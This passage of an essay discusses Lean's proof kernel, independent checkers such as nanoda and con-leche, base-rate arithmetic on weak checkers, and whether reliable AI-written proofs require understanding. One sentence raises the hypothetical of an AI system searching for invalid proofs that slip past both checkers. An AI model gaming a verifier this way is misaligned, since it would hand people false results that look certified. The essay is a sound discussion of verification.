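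Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, drew a pessimistic lesson from this. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker adds protection, but less than the one-in-a-million calculation implies, because a system that searches for anything the checkers will accept may find an invalid proof that gets past both. That worry is still hypothetical for Lean. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to.

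Joachim Breitner responded to the bugs by developing con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. The Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof. Bugs in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so the community also used a version written in another programming language.

A whole system can therefore be reliable whether or not the model writing the proofs understands them, but only where a sound check exists. Generating hundreds of attempts works for proofs because Lean almost never accepts a bad one. Checks against documents are much weaker. If only 1% of answers were correct and a checker judged them with 88% accuracy, about 93% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. For a biography or a medical opinion, the model therefore has to be right much more often to begin with.

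### Does the understanding belong to the checker's designers?

A defender of premise 2 can reply that human understanding still explains the reliability. Lean's designers understood logic, and the experts who vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis understood number theory. If they had been confused, Lean's acceptance of a proof would be weak evidence that the hypothesis is true.

That is true, but the designers had to understand only the general rules of proof, not this particular proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, while looking forward to work that would explain its new ideas.

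The reply also leaves the argument from missing understanding unsound. If the designers' understanding counts as part of the system, then the system has understanding and premise 1 is false of it. If it doesn't count, then a system without understanding produces reliable proofs, and premise 2 is false, at least for formal mathematics.

It is also becoming harder to say who the designers are. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote the checker con-leche and the proof of its consistency under Breitner's heavy supervision, and that Lean's official kernel then checked the proof. People still decided what the checker had to guarantee.
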